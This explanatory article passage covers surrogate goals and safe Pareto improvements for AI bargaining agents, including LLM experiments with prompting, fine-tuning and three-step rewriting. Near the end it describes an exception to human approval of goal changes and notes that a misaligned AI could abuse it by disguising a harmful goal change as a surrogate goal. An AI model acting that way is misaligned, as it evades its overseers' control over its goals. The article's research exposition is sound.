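Surrogate goals are only one way to do this. Two AI agents could agree to bargain as they otherwise would, but to accept the result of a simulated war if they fail to reach a deal. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, one agent demands 50% of a contested resource, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if the first refuses. They could keep those demands but agree in advance that, if they clash, they will fight without the device, so that the resource survives.

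### Building surrogate goals into language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could respond in this way. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money and a pointless threat, such as spending money on pineapple pizzas. They tried four methods:

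- They explained surrogate goals in the prompt and told the model to adopt one.
- They fine-tuned the model on examples in which it answered threats to burn money as it had answered ordinary ones.
- They split the task into three steps. The model first checked for a threat to burn money, then rewrote it as the matching ordinary threat, and finally answered the rewritten version in a fresh conversation.
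- They used the same three steps but fine-tuned the model to do the rewriting.

Fine-tuning and the three-step methods worked much better than the prompt alone. The separate conversations help because the model that answers is never told that the real threat is harmless, so that information can't lead it to treat the threat less seriously.

The researchers also tested whether the methods changed how the models responded to burning money when nobody was making a threat, using 1,216 scenarios in which an agent could prevent the burning. The chance that the agent stepped in changed by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points with the three-step method, depending on the model, and by about 9 points with fine-tuning. An agent that spent its owner's money to keep other people's money from burning would serve its owner poorly, so the three-step method looks best overall.

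These were old models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. It struggled with the three-step method and produced usable answers in just 55 of the 101 scenarios. Newer models would probably follow the steps more reliably. The experiment didn't include a real threatener, so it doesn't show whether a real threatener would switch to the harmless threat.

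In early trials with simpler prompts, some models never gave in to threats, while others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues had to write more elaborate prompts before the models' answers varied sensibly. They suspect that threats in the training text are rarely pointless, so models learn to treat every threat as one that matters to its target. Anyone could exploit an agent that did this by inventing a threat that took almost no effort or money to carry out.

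### Why a threatener might not go along

The main worry is that making conflict less harmful will encourage agents to bargain harder. If the bakery's agent reasons that burned money hurts nobody it cares about, it may give in only 20% of the time instead of 60%. The rival would then lose an average of $36 by threatening to burn money, while threatening to run advertisements would still earn it $80. The rival would go back to threatening advertisements, and the bakery would lose its protection.

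DiGiovanni discusses two conditions that could prevent this. The first is that an agent's demands should not depend on whether the other side takes part in the arrangement. The second is stricter: the agent should also demand what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the other side would not take part. An agent would meet the first condition but fail the second if, for example, it demanded 60% from everyone because it expected most conflicts to be harmless, when it would otherwise have demanded 50%. Researchers have not settled whether the stricter condition is necessary. If it is, owners should probably give an agent its surrogate goal before it makes any other commitments, so that it has something to lose when it decides how hard to bargain.

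The rival also has to believe that the agent really has the goal. The bakery could claim that its agent aims to prevent money from being burned, and then tell it to ignore threats to burn money. DiGiovanni suggests that if the owner hands all the decisions to the agent, the rival might have to check only the agent's goals, without proof about situations that never arose. Most people who might threaten a company's AI agent today couldn't check even its goals. A human blackmailer who had never heard of surrogate goals would make the ordinary threat.

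Two agents might also prefer different safe Pareto improvements and fight over which to use. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under certain conditions, agents can avoid this and end up no worse off than if they had given in completely to the other side's demands. The proof assumes that the agents commit independently, can check how each other's commitments would respond to alternatives, and don't expect to be punished for offering a safer outcome, and any of these assumptions could fail in practice.

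Oesterheld has raised a more basic problem. The surrogate goal is better for the bakery than its original strategy for handling threats, but a third approach might be better still, such as using an agent that rarely gives in to threats of any kind. So comparing the surrogate goal only with the original strategy doesn't show that the bakery should choose it. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to solve this problem by looking for changes that improve on every strategy the parties might start from.

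If safe Pareto improvements are as good as their supporters think, highly capable AIs might adopt them without any help. DiGiovanni thinks they probably will, but worries that earlier decisions could prevent this. For example, a developer might sensibly forbid an AI from changing its goals without human approval, but the AI then couldn't adopt a surrogate goal in a crisis when no human could respond. DiGiovanni suggests a narrow exception for that case. A misaligned AI could abuse the exception by describing a harmful change to its goals as a surrogate goal.

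Surrogate goals would also do little to protect a person whom an AI threatened directly. People can't decide to fear burned money as much as they fear losing their savings, and an AI would have no reason to believe them if they said they did. They could get this protection only by letting their own AI agent answer the threat.
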